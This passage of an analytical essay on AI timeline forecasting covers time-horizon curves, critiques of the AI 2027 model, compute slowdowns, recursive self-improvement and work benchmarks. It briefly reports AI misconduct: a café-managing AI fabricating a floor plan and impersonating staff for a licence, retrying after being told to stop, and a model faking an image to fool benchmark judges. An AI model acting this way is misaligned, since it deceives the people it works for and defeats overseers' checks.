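| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last column, a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the 10-year horizon by only eight months. So choosing this curve settles most of the forecast before considering the AIs' current ability. That can be reasonable only if there is a good argument for the curve.

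The main argument against an exponential trend is that AIs will one day do better than people at coding tasks of every length. If the "horizon" is the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a human, it must become infinite when that happens, but an exponential curve is always finite.

Kokotajlo's toy model shows how this could happen gradually. In the model, an AI does well straight away but gains less from extra time than a person does. The AI's horizon is the time the person takes to overtake it. If the AI starts 1 point ahead and gains b points an hour while the person gains 1, the horizon is 1/(1 − b) hours. For example, if b starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 at each step, the horizon goes from 2 hours to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and then becomes infinite when b reaches 1, because the person never catches up.

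A physicist debated with Kokotajlo in the AI Futures Project comments whether an AI's time horizon could become infinite. The physicist argued that METR measures the length of task on which an AI succeeds half or 80% of the time, not when a person overtakes an AI, and that this length should stay finite for any finite system. The physicist also argued that an AI would be superhuman long before its horizon became infinite, because a software engineer does only about ten years of actual engineering in a career. Chess programs, for example, are far better than any human player but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles.

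Kokotajlo conceded that the straight lines were a simplification, but said that curves that flatten out lead to the same qualitative result. He also agreed that an exponential trend with a lower threshold was a reasonable alternative. The physicist's point about METR's definition seems right for a forecaster who is predicting METR's chart. But it doesn't show that useful ability will grow at a steady rate, because the two kinds of horizon could diverge as AIs approach human performance on long tasks.

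The choice of curve can matter more than any other assumption. In December 2025, switching to an exponential curve moved Kokotajlo's date for Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. Using the faster recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. Kwa found that changing how quickly doublings speed up could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049, and therefore left time horizons out of the simpler model. Using uplift reduces the problem because the threshold is only a few doublings away, so a bend in the curve changes the date less.

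### The critique of the AI 2027 model

titotal's wider objection was that the data could not justify any particular superexponential curve. METR then had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past almost equally well. By 2030, one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A set of six stories about the same data, none of which titotal endorsed, gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to about ten years away to never.

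The critique also found problems in how the model treated uncertainty. The model gave about 40% of its probability to the superexponential curve, but fixed α at 10% and today's horizon at 15 minutes in every simulation. The curve labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially, because the model added a speed-up from AI research assistance to every curve. The post described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by hand.

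titotal tested the research speed-up by running its formula backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the model's own forecasters had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster over that period.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied beneath the critique. They accepted several mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty, and agreed that a graph they had circulated didn't represent the model's typical output. Lifland had already put a range on α in an updated version. They also dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, which relied on the shrinking delay between training an AI and releasing it. titotal had shown that accounting for this shrinking delay makes true progress look slower, not faster.

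They argued that a model can include more than the data can establish, because forecasting AI requires estimates of things nobody has measured, and leaving out an important factor is also a guess about it. They found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than their own and still considered their model the best available. They first wrote that the critique would not shift their overall median much, then added that the resulting changes plausibly might.

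titotal was largely right on the narrower points, many of which were conceded in the reply. The reply is stronger on the need for judgement. titotal's six stories show that past data can't be used to determine which curve is right, but a person making plans still has to give each story some probability. A forecaster should therefore spread probability over several curves and say that the weights are judgements.

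The December 2025 model replaced this one and put the arrival of a superhuman coder three to five years later. About two years of that change came from a lower estimate of how much AI assistance would speed up research before that milestone. The earlier model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and its code had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up between present AIs and a superhuman coder. titotal had criticised the same part of the earlier model with a different argument.

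### Reading yearly figures from a published forecast

The August update reports the model's results and each author's own forecast after considering the model's faults. With the settings chosen by Brendan Halstead, the third author, the model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

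In Halstead's own forecast, the chance that Automated Coder has not arrived falls from 100% in mid-August 2026 to 40% in January 2030, 3.4 years later. If h is the average yearly probability of arrival, then (1 − h)^3.4 = 0.4 and h is about 24%. Over the next five years that chance falls from 40% to 20%, so (1 − h)⁵ = 0.5 and h is about 13%. The unadjusted model gives about 30% for the first period and just under 20% for the second. Halstead lowered both of the model's cumulative probabilities by ten percentage points, which cut the yearly probability by about a fifth in the first period and about a third in the second.

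The three authors' final forecasts differ most after their medians. The last two columns are illustrative calculations from the dates that each author published.

| Author | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Average yearly probability between the 10% and 50% dates | Average yearly probability between the 50% and 90% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 51% | 49% |
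| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 25% | 7% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 20% | 4% |

If Automated Coder hasn't arrived by the median date, Kokotajlo would still expect it at almost the same rate as before, while Lifland and Halstead would conclude that something was probably wrong with the trend. Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in it and for the possibility that AI companies run short of useful training data. Lifland had earlier moved the AI 2027 model's median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and thought that adjustment had worked out well.

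These differences come from the authors' judgements outside the model as well as their settings within it. A reader who wants a yearly probability for the early 2030s therefore learns more from an author's reasons for doubting the model than from the simulation.

### Do three anchors that agree count as three?

Kokotajlo was "struck" that uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave similar dates for Automated Coder. He reported guessing each parameter without working out what date it would produce. The agreement made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's. He also moved the forecast one month earlier because a separate comparison between events and the AI 2027 scenario pointed to mid-2027.

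Independent estimates that agree do justify more confidence. If three estimates are equally uncertain and their errors are unrelated, the error of their average is typically only 58% as large as the error of one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has 93% of the error of a single estimate, so the second and third estimates add almost nothing. (These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured the correlation between the anchors.)

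The correlation is probably high because one person chose the values for all three anchors, with one general sense of how fast AI is moving. The anchors also feed into the same model, with the same assumptions about computing power and about how AI will speed up research. They share some data as well, because the revenue anchor depends on the ECI and an ECI trend was used to correct the doubling time of uplift.

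The authors acknowledge part of this in a footnote, where they write that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

The three forecasters' final medians run from November 2027 to January 2030, even though all three had the same three anchors available. This suggests that the choice of forecaster matters more than the choice of anchor. A better test would have different people set the parameters for each anchor, without seeing one another's results.

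Kwa's model provides a partly independent check, since a different person built it and it doesn't use time horizons or revenue. It still predicts very powerful AI by the mid-2030s, and Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But Kwa took the structure from the AI Futures Project's model, and the parameter values from educated guesses in other timelines models and from asking around.

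By November 2026, there was evidence that all the August forecasts shared an error. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI had sped up overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Using three anchors could not reveal this error, because they all share the part of the model that turns better AI into faster research.

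To update the forecast quickly, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter distributions but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than Automated Coder, was February 2027. The median was later when they also required AI to have sped up progress by about 1.2 times in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most futures that matched the new estimate alone.

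Filtering is a sound way to learn from new evidence when the original distributions are reasonable. Here it relied on the few per cent of futures that Lifland and colleagues had considered least likely, and the speeds in those futures come from the extreme ends of parameter ranges that were mostly guesses. The researchers also tried simpler extrapolations, including one of self-reported labour uplift and one of the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated. Most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several again relied on information from the staff of one company.

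## Will the pace of improvement itself change?

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes its causes will continue. Spending, chips and electricity for AI probably can't keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030, which would lower the yearly probability of transformative AI after that. If AI speeds up AI research, the probability would rise, perhaps well before 2030. If governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development, the probability would fall from the time they started.

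### Money, chips and power

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, argues that cost could limit the growth of computing power for AI. This computing power is growing about threefold a year, and the article forecasts that this will continue until at least 2028. By then, companies will have data centres that could train a model using 100 times as much computation as GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, which companies could afford only if AI earned trillions.

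Chips are a harder problem. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced capacity to phones, so AI could grow by taking over that capacity. AI chips now use about half of TSMC's advanced capacity, so after one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories. Those factories need lithography machines that only ASML makes. Even at full output, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power for AI will grow by about 50% a year instead of 200%. Electricity is another constraint. AI chips may use 4% of US power by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%.

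None of these limits is firm. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the current price for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, but could invest far more if AI revenue reached trillions of dollars.

The supply of new chips is already growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown wasn't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

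The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A June 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by five of the largest builders would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

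Computing power would still grow for years after investment levelled off. Because additions are growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all AI computing power is less than a year old. If companies then added chips at a constant rate and none wore out, the total would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Newer chips can also increase the capacity to run AI agents faster than they increase computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

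The slowdown could last a long time, though. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that the largest training systems were growing 3.55-fold a year. At that pace, a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably couldn't happen unless AI had become much more useful. Once spending stops rising, growth falls to about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would then take another 22 years. One reader replied that if growth in computing slowed sharply by 2029, they expected AI progress to become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to make full use of the chips they have.

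### How much would slower computing delay a milestone?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived that if growth in computing power halves, growth in METR's time horizon halves too. They assume the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments that also need computing power. Fewer new chips would therefore slow both training and the discovery of better algorithms.

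They checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. Ten times as much training computation made the horizon nearly three times as long. The relation was nearly straight on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off for the largest models.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections, in which the growth of computing slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon was then projected to reach one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. The slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the progress toward them remains to be made when it begins.

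Those dates now look less plausible. At the growth rates METR has measured over periods starting in 2019 or later, AIs would reach a one-month horizon between early 2027 and August 2028, so a slowdown from 2028 would barely delay it. The rule also doesn't account for horizons doubling faster after 2023, since OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, without a similar speedup. The rule is more useful for milestones that need horizons of years, which are still far enough away for a slowdown to matter.

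### Does the yearly probability fall after 2030?

80,000 Hours concludes that if AI capable of contributing to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, the yearly probability of its arrival "decreases substantially". The article gives rough weights of 40% to transformative AI within a few years, 30% to a slower arrival before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the first 40% covers arrival by the end of 2029, the yearly probability falls mildly, from an average of about 15% until then to 11% from 2030 to 2035. The author says the weights can move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day".

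A 2025 forum forecast assigns probabilities to increases in training computation instead of to years. It gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving during the next tenfold increase, 20% during the one after that, and 50% during the following thousandfold increase, which would last until 2045. The last three columns of the table are illustrative calculations.

| Growth in computation | Probability assigned in 2025 | If AGI has not arrived before | Chance per tenfold increase | Average yearly probability |
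|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, 2025–2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% | about 3% |
| Tenfold, 2028–2030 | 20% | 22% | 22% | about 8% |
| Thousandfold, 2031–2045 | 50% | 71% | 34% | about 8% |

The *yearly probability* stays the same after 2030, even though the probability assigned to each calendar year halves, from nearly 7 percentage points to just over 3. Computing power grows more slowly, but each tenfold increase is more likely to be enough for transformative AI, partly because researchers have more time to work with it. The forecast's median of about 2034 also fits a constant yearly probability of 8% from 2031.

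So a slowdown in computing doesn't necessarily lower the yearly probability. The probability falls if the slowdown is severe, or if the forecaster gives a lot of weight to the possibility that more computation won't be enough. The forum forecast leaves only 20% for after 2045, including some for a coordinated pause.

### What decides whether the research loop accelerates?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI can do all of its own research and still improve more and more slowly, if each discovery makes the next one much harder.

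*Algorithmic efficiency* here means how little computation it takes to train an AI to a given level. For example, the computation needed to match GPT-2 on one standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Past efficiency improvements can make new ones easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AIs, which can help find further improvements.

The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The total is

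total elasticity = a + b × c

where a is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and c is the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements. If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with no additional researchers or chips. If it is below 1, progress without them gradually fades.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.9. The total, a + bc, is then 0.85. When efficiency rises by 10%, researchers and AIs produce only about 8.5% more improvement per year, so percentage growth slows. If AIs become twice as useful for research, c rises to 1.8 and the total to 1.3, and percentage growth speeds up.

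A loop with a total elasticity below 1 still speeds up progress while companies keep adding chips and staff. In this type of model, the long-run growth rate is proportional to 1/(1 − total elasticity). Raising the total from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore doubles the rate of progress, although the loop still can't sustain itself. So a forecaster who expects no intelligence explosion may still need to raise the yearly probability a lot.

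Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Based on gains reported by AI engineers, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, 9% per point would multiply research productivity by about 3.6 annually, and 15% by about eight. They describe their estimates as back-of-the-envelope, and the 9% figure is subject to the problems of self-reported uplift.

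In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times. A loop that hasn't reached the critical point can also produce a speed-up of that size, so the estimate doesn't show that the loop has passed it. But the estimate does make the loop harder to ignore when forecasting 2027.

### What could hold the loop back?

AI might automate most research but leave people to choose what to study. Useful data could run short, or companies could lack the chips to train new models, run AI researchers or test their ideas. How much a shortage of chips for testing matters depends on how easily thinking can substitute for experiments. A million AI researchers can make progress with today's chips if they can find ideas by careful reasoning, but they'll spend most of their time waiting if every idea needs a large experiment.

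Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether research labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model and got opposite answers, so forecasters have little reason to be confident in either.

The METR note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), which has the same title as the longer paper, also considers a loop that improves only the skills useful for AI research. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

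### Kwa's simplified model

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR is useful here because it includes both the research loop and a slowdown in inputs. It has two main equations. The first gives the rate at which software efficiency, S, improves:

S′ = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. People work only on the remaining share, so as f rises, each remaining task gets more human attention. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

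The second equation, rearranged here to give the odds of automation, is

f/(1 − f) = (C × S/H)^v

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research, and v sets how quickly automation responds to further progress. The two equations form a loop, because better software raises f and a higher f speeds up work on software.

| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
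| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/v (higher means slower automation) | 1.5–4.2 |
| β (higher means improvements get harder faster) | 0.3–1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8–1, with labour's part 12–35% of the total |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then from 2-fold in 2030 down to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

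A rough calculation comes close to the model's median. At the start of 2026, effective compute grows 2.6 × 5 = 13-fold a year. With middle values for the other inputs, the odds of automation double about every nine months. Rising from 0.6 (a 37.5% share) to 99 (a 99% share) takes a little over seven doublings, until late 2031. The full simulation, which also slows the growth of staff and chips, gives a median in 2032.

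Kwa's forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Applying the test from Cunningham and colleagues to Kwa's equations gives a total elasticity of 1 − β + αvf, which is about 0.4 with middle values and full automation. Even the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give 0.93, below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself. Most simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Growth in chips and staff accounts for much of this increase, and most of the automation happens before that growth has slowed very far.

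Even a β of 0.9, near the pessimistic end, moves the median only to 2034. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, which means that efficiency must rise about 37-fold for AI to go from automating 50% of research to 73%. Labour's share of the exponents makes little difference, because automated labour and computing power both grow quickly.

Besides ruling out full automation, Kwa cautiously assumed that automated tasks can't replace human ones, and left out AIs with better research judgement than people. A less cautious assumption, that labour can partly make up for scarce computing power, brings the date forward. Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether labour can do this. Kwa argues that the assumption matters little, because labour and computing power grow at about the same rate in the slower simulations.

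An early check also fits the model. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued in July 2026 that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged each day implied an uplift above 2x for individual researchers. The middle of Kwa's February ranges implies about 1.9x by July. But Kwa derived the July figure from standard economic assumptions and one company's data, so the agreement is only weak support.

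The simulations also leave out futures in which progress stalls. Kwa describes such a stall as inputs slowing around 2030 while companies find no new architecture or anything else worth spending their resources on. A forecaster who considers this possible has to account for it separately, which would mostly lower the yearly probability for the 2030s.

### Which change comes first?

The research loop would speed up progress and the input limits would slow it down, so their timing matters. This illustration again uses the uncertain threshold, about 10 doublings away with a standard deviation of 4, and starts with progress at 1.5 doublings a year. In the third column, progress falls to 0.5 doublings a year from 2031, close to the fall in computing growth that 80,000 Hours describes. In the fourth, AI research assistance doubles the pace from 2029. The last column combines both changes.

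| Year | Steady pace | Inputs slow from 2031 | AI doubles the pace from 2029 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2028 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2029 | 5% | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| 2030 | 8% | 8% | 29% | 29% |
| 2031 | 13% | 4% | 48% | 16% |
| 2032 | 18% | 4% | 66% | 20% |
| **Cumulative by end of 2032** | **40%** | **22%** | **89%** | **60%** |

When both changes happen, the cumulative probability is higher than at a steady pace, because much of the progress toward transformative AI comes before inputs slow. If the loop strengthened only after 2032, the figure for 2032 would be 22%. 80,000 Hours describes this as a race between AI's growing contribution to research and money and researchers running out. The yearly probability for 2027 is the same in every column because neither change has happened yet. If the loop is already speeding up progress in 2026, as the November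 evidence suggests, the 2027 row is too low as well.

### Allowing for a deliberate slowdown

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began assuming in its forecasts that there would be no deliberate slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the project's supporting documents had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for political delays, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. A difference between the older and newer forecasts may therefore partly reflect a change in what the group was forecasting.

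When a slowdown would make the milestone less likely by some date without ruling it out, the unconditional probability is a weighted average:

unconditional probability = (1 − p) × probability without a slowdown + p × probability with one

Here p is the chance of a slowdown. For example, take Halstead's forecast for Automated Coder and suppose there is a 30% chance that governments halt progress for five years starting in January 2029, after which it resumes at the old pace.

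| Automated Coder by | No slowdown | Five-year halt | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| January 2030 | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| January 2035 | 80% | 60% | 74% |

The cumulative probability for January 2030 drops by only three percentage points, but the yearly probability for 2029 drops from 20% to 14%. An earlier halt would have a larger effect. If it began in January 2027, when Halstead's cumulative probability is 10%, the unconditional probability for January 2030 would be 45%.

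The calculation also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI improves. But governments would probably be more willing to act if progress alarmed them, so a halt may be most likely in the futures where the milestone is closest. If a halt has a 50% chance in futures where Automated Coder would otherwise arrive in 2029, the yearly probability for 2029 falls to 10%, half the conditional figure.

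This adjustment matters because people are trying to bring about a slowdown. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and *How to pace the US frontier* in August, so some of the forecasters who assume no slowdown are also proposing one. Among other forecasts, 80,000 Hours gives its weights "absent a major pause", whereas the forum forecast includes the possibility of a pause in its 20% for after 2045.

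## When a trend reaches its target, is the world transformed?

Forecasters mostly extrapolate trends in how well AI does software work with checkable answers. Extending one of these trends estimates when AI will acquire that skill, but the forecaster still has to judge how much the world would change as a result. Toby Ord's July 2026 list of fourteen common mistakes about AI timelines includes "extrapolating trends with no clear finish line". METR's time horizons are one such trend.

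### How test tasks differ from jobs

METR's automatically scored tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR found that AIs did worse on its messier tasks. Code can also pass every test and still be something a colleague would refuse to use, and METR found that AIs' performance "drops substantially" when scoring is based on the whole result instead of automatic tests.

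Estimates of the gap vary a lot. In a March 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. On software tasks that need no new ideas and that an AI can easily check for itself, Greenblatt thought they were about 20 times longer. By these estimates, an AI with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of 4 to 6 hours on a company's ordinary work and 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easily checked software tasks. The 133-fold gap that Naam reported for OpenAI's own work is far larger, but it is based on an extrapolated horizon.

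The AI does so well on easily checked tasks because it can write its own tests and keep improving its work until the work passes. It still makes mistakes and poor choices, but it can usually find and fix them, whereas without tests one bad decision can ruin the project.

AIs haven't automated office jobs either, despite a near-perfect score on office tasks. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best AIs beat the professionals about 40% of the time. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin's review of the year's evidence for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that by July 2026 graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But most of the work in those 44 occupations still needs people. The improvement may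 also be smaller than it looks, because the later graders were AIs and the earlier ones were people.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, had predicted roughly this. A GDPval task comes as a single prompt with the necessary files attached, whereas an employee has to find out what the client wants, search through irrelevant documents and respond to feedback. They expected high scores to lead people to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results, as had already happened in programming.

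### The Remote Labor Index

One benchmark uses work that people have sold. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours, and the whole set cost about $144,000. One 60-hour project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features.

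The AI receives the client's brief and files, works alone, and submits a finished product. Three people then compare it with the professional's work. The AI succeeds if most of them judge that its version is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects on which it succeeds.

In October 2025 the best AI succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic. Nearly half of the submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about one in six contained corrupted or empty files. The six successful projects were also cheaper than average, together worth only 1.2% of the total value.

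Scores then rose quickly, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes. By July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) put the best score at 16.1%. The latest result is in the benchmark table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | Best AI tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
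| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score represents about 99 of 240 projects. With so few projects, chance alone could move the score by about six percentage points either way, by an illustrative calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, so the record depends on a single model that is far ahead of the others.

Part of the increase comes from better testing. The first AIs had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours, provides more than 30 professional programs, and has a second AI criticise the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. But Brand and Burnham report that the testers had already extended the time limit and added software when they evaluated Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only about 4%, so better models probably explain most of the rise since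 then.

The score also depends on the judge. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match human verdicts on older AI models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human judges gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. Trusting how impressive an AI's work looks on the surface is another mistake on Ord's list.

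Anthropic's table doesn't identify the judges for the 41.3% score. Scale Labs, which helped create the index, runs the index's human evaluations, so people probably judged this score. If an automated judge with the same bias had produced it, the true score would be between 14% and 18%, about the same as Fable 5's.

If the score is right, the odds of success rose from 0.026 to 0.70 in a little over a year, which is 4.8 doublings. If the odds grow exponentially, as Kwa's model assumes for AI research, then at that pace they would reach 9, a score of 90%, around September 2027. This illustration is probably too optimistic because it treats the improvements in testing as progress by the AIs.

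Even then, the index would cover only part of remote work. It draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), working in a team, or waiting months to see whether something worked. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at these kinds of work. Ord describes the underlying mistake as believing that the current benchmark is the last one. AIs have repeatedly mastered benchmarks they once failed, and people have then noticed something else the AIs couldn't do. This might happen once more or ten more times.

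Mazeika and colleagues also give a reason to expect fewer layers. When calculators replaced human computers, those people could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do. An AI that could do all current remote work without having been trained narrowly for it would probably have general skills that let it learn the new jobs too. The number of layers also matters less if AIs get through each later layer as fast as the current one.

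Results on the index are a further reason not to extend METR's trend to all remote work. AIs fail more often on METR's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that their success on the index stays level or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. AIs finish some work that takes people hours, such as digital art, in minutes, but fail at transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly in some cases. We therefore can't infer from a forecast of a one-month time horizon in software when AI will be able to do a month of design work.

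### AIs in charge of a business

Training AI to run a business is harder than training it to do a freelance project, because the results of a business decision may take months to appear and may never be clear. Wiblin reviewed several experiments in which AI ran a business, all from before July 2026.

In a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. By July, AIs were finishing with about $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The best strategy is rather artificial, though, because it involves talking suppliers into providing stock almost for free. Some newer models also score worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

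The AI Village gives a group of AIs real projects to organise. Over one to two years they raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, and held an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Early models lost track of what they were doing and needed people to step in. Later models could manage without help but spent too much time planning.

Andon Labs went further and put AIs in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and ordered food on most days. But it made up a floor plan when applying for outdoor seating, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them. After two months, $16,000 of its original $18,000 was gone.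 The shop's AI handled daily operations reasonably well but almost entirely neglected long-term strategy. Its balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

Two businesses are a very small sample, and many cafés that people open also fail. It is progress that these two functioned at all. Wiblin says AIs have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work. Nobody knows whether they are improving faster or slower at this work than on clean tasks, because no common measure covers both. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions for predicting when AI will affect society on a large scale.

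A test called AA-Briefcase might help answer this. It gives AIs about a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and colleagues who want different things. In July the best model, Fable 5, completed everything asked of it in about 3% of tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% against a list of criteria on a later version of the test, up from 61.5% for Fable 5.1. These scores aren't comparable with the 3%, because an AI can meet two thirds of the criteria on every task without fully completing one.

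### Is AI research an exception?

AI that can't run a café might still automate AI research, and could then help develop the skills it lacks. Forecasters focus so much on software mainly for this reason. Ord replies that people who argue this way often imagine AI research as just programming. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice conceptual problems, and invent new designs.

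Greenblatt's post sorts this work by how easily an AI can check it. An AI can check its work when it writes a faster version of an experiment from a precise description, builds internal tools, or tests prompts against a cheap benchmark. Checking a change to a full-sized training run is harder because it takes an expensive experiment. Most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try and what the results mean. In March Greenblatt thought AIs had quite poor judgement, and that it was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. At that rate, matching the best experts at using scarce computing power seemed at least several years away.

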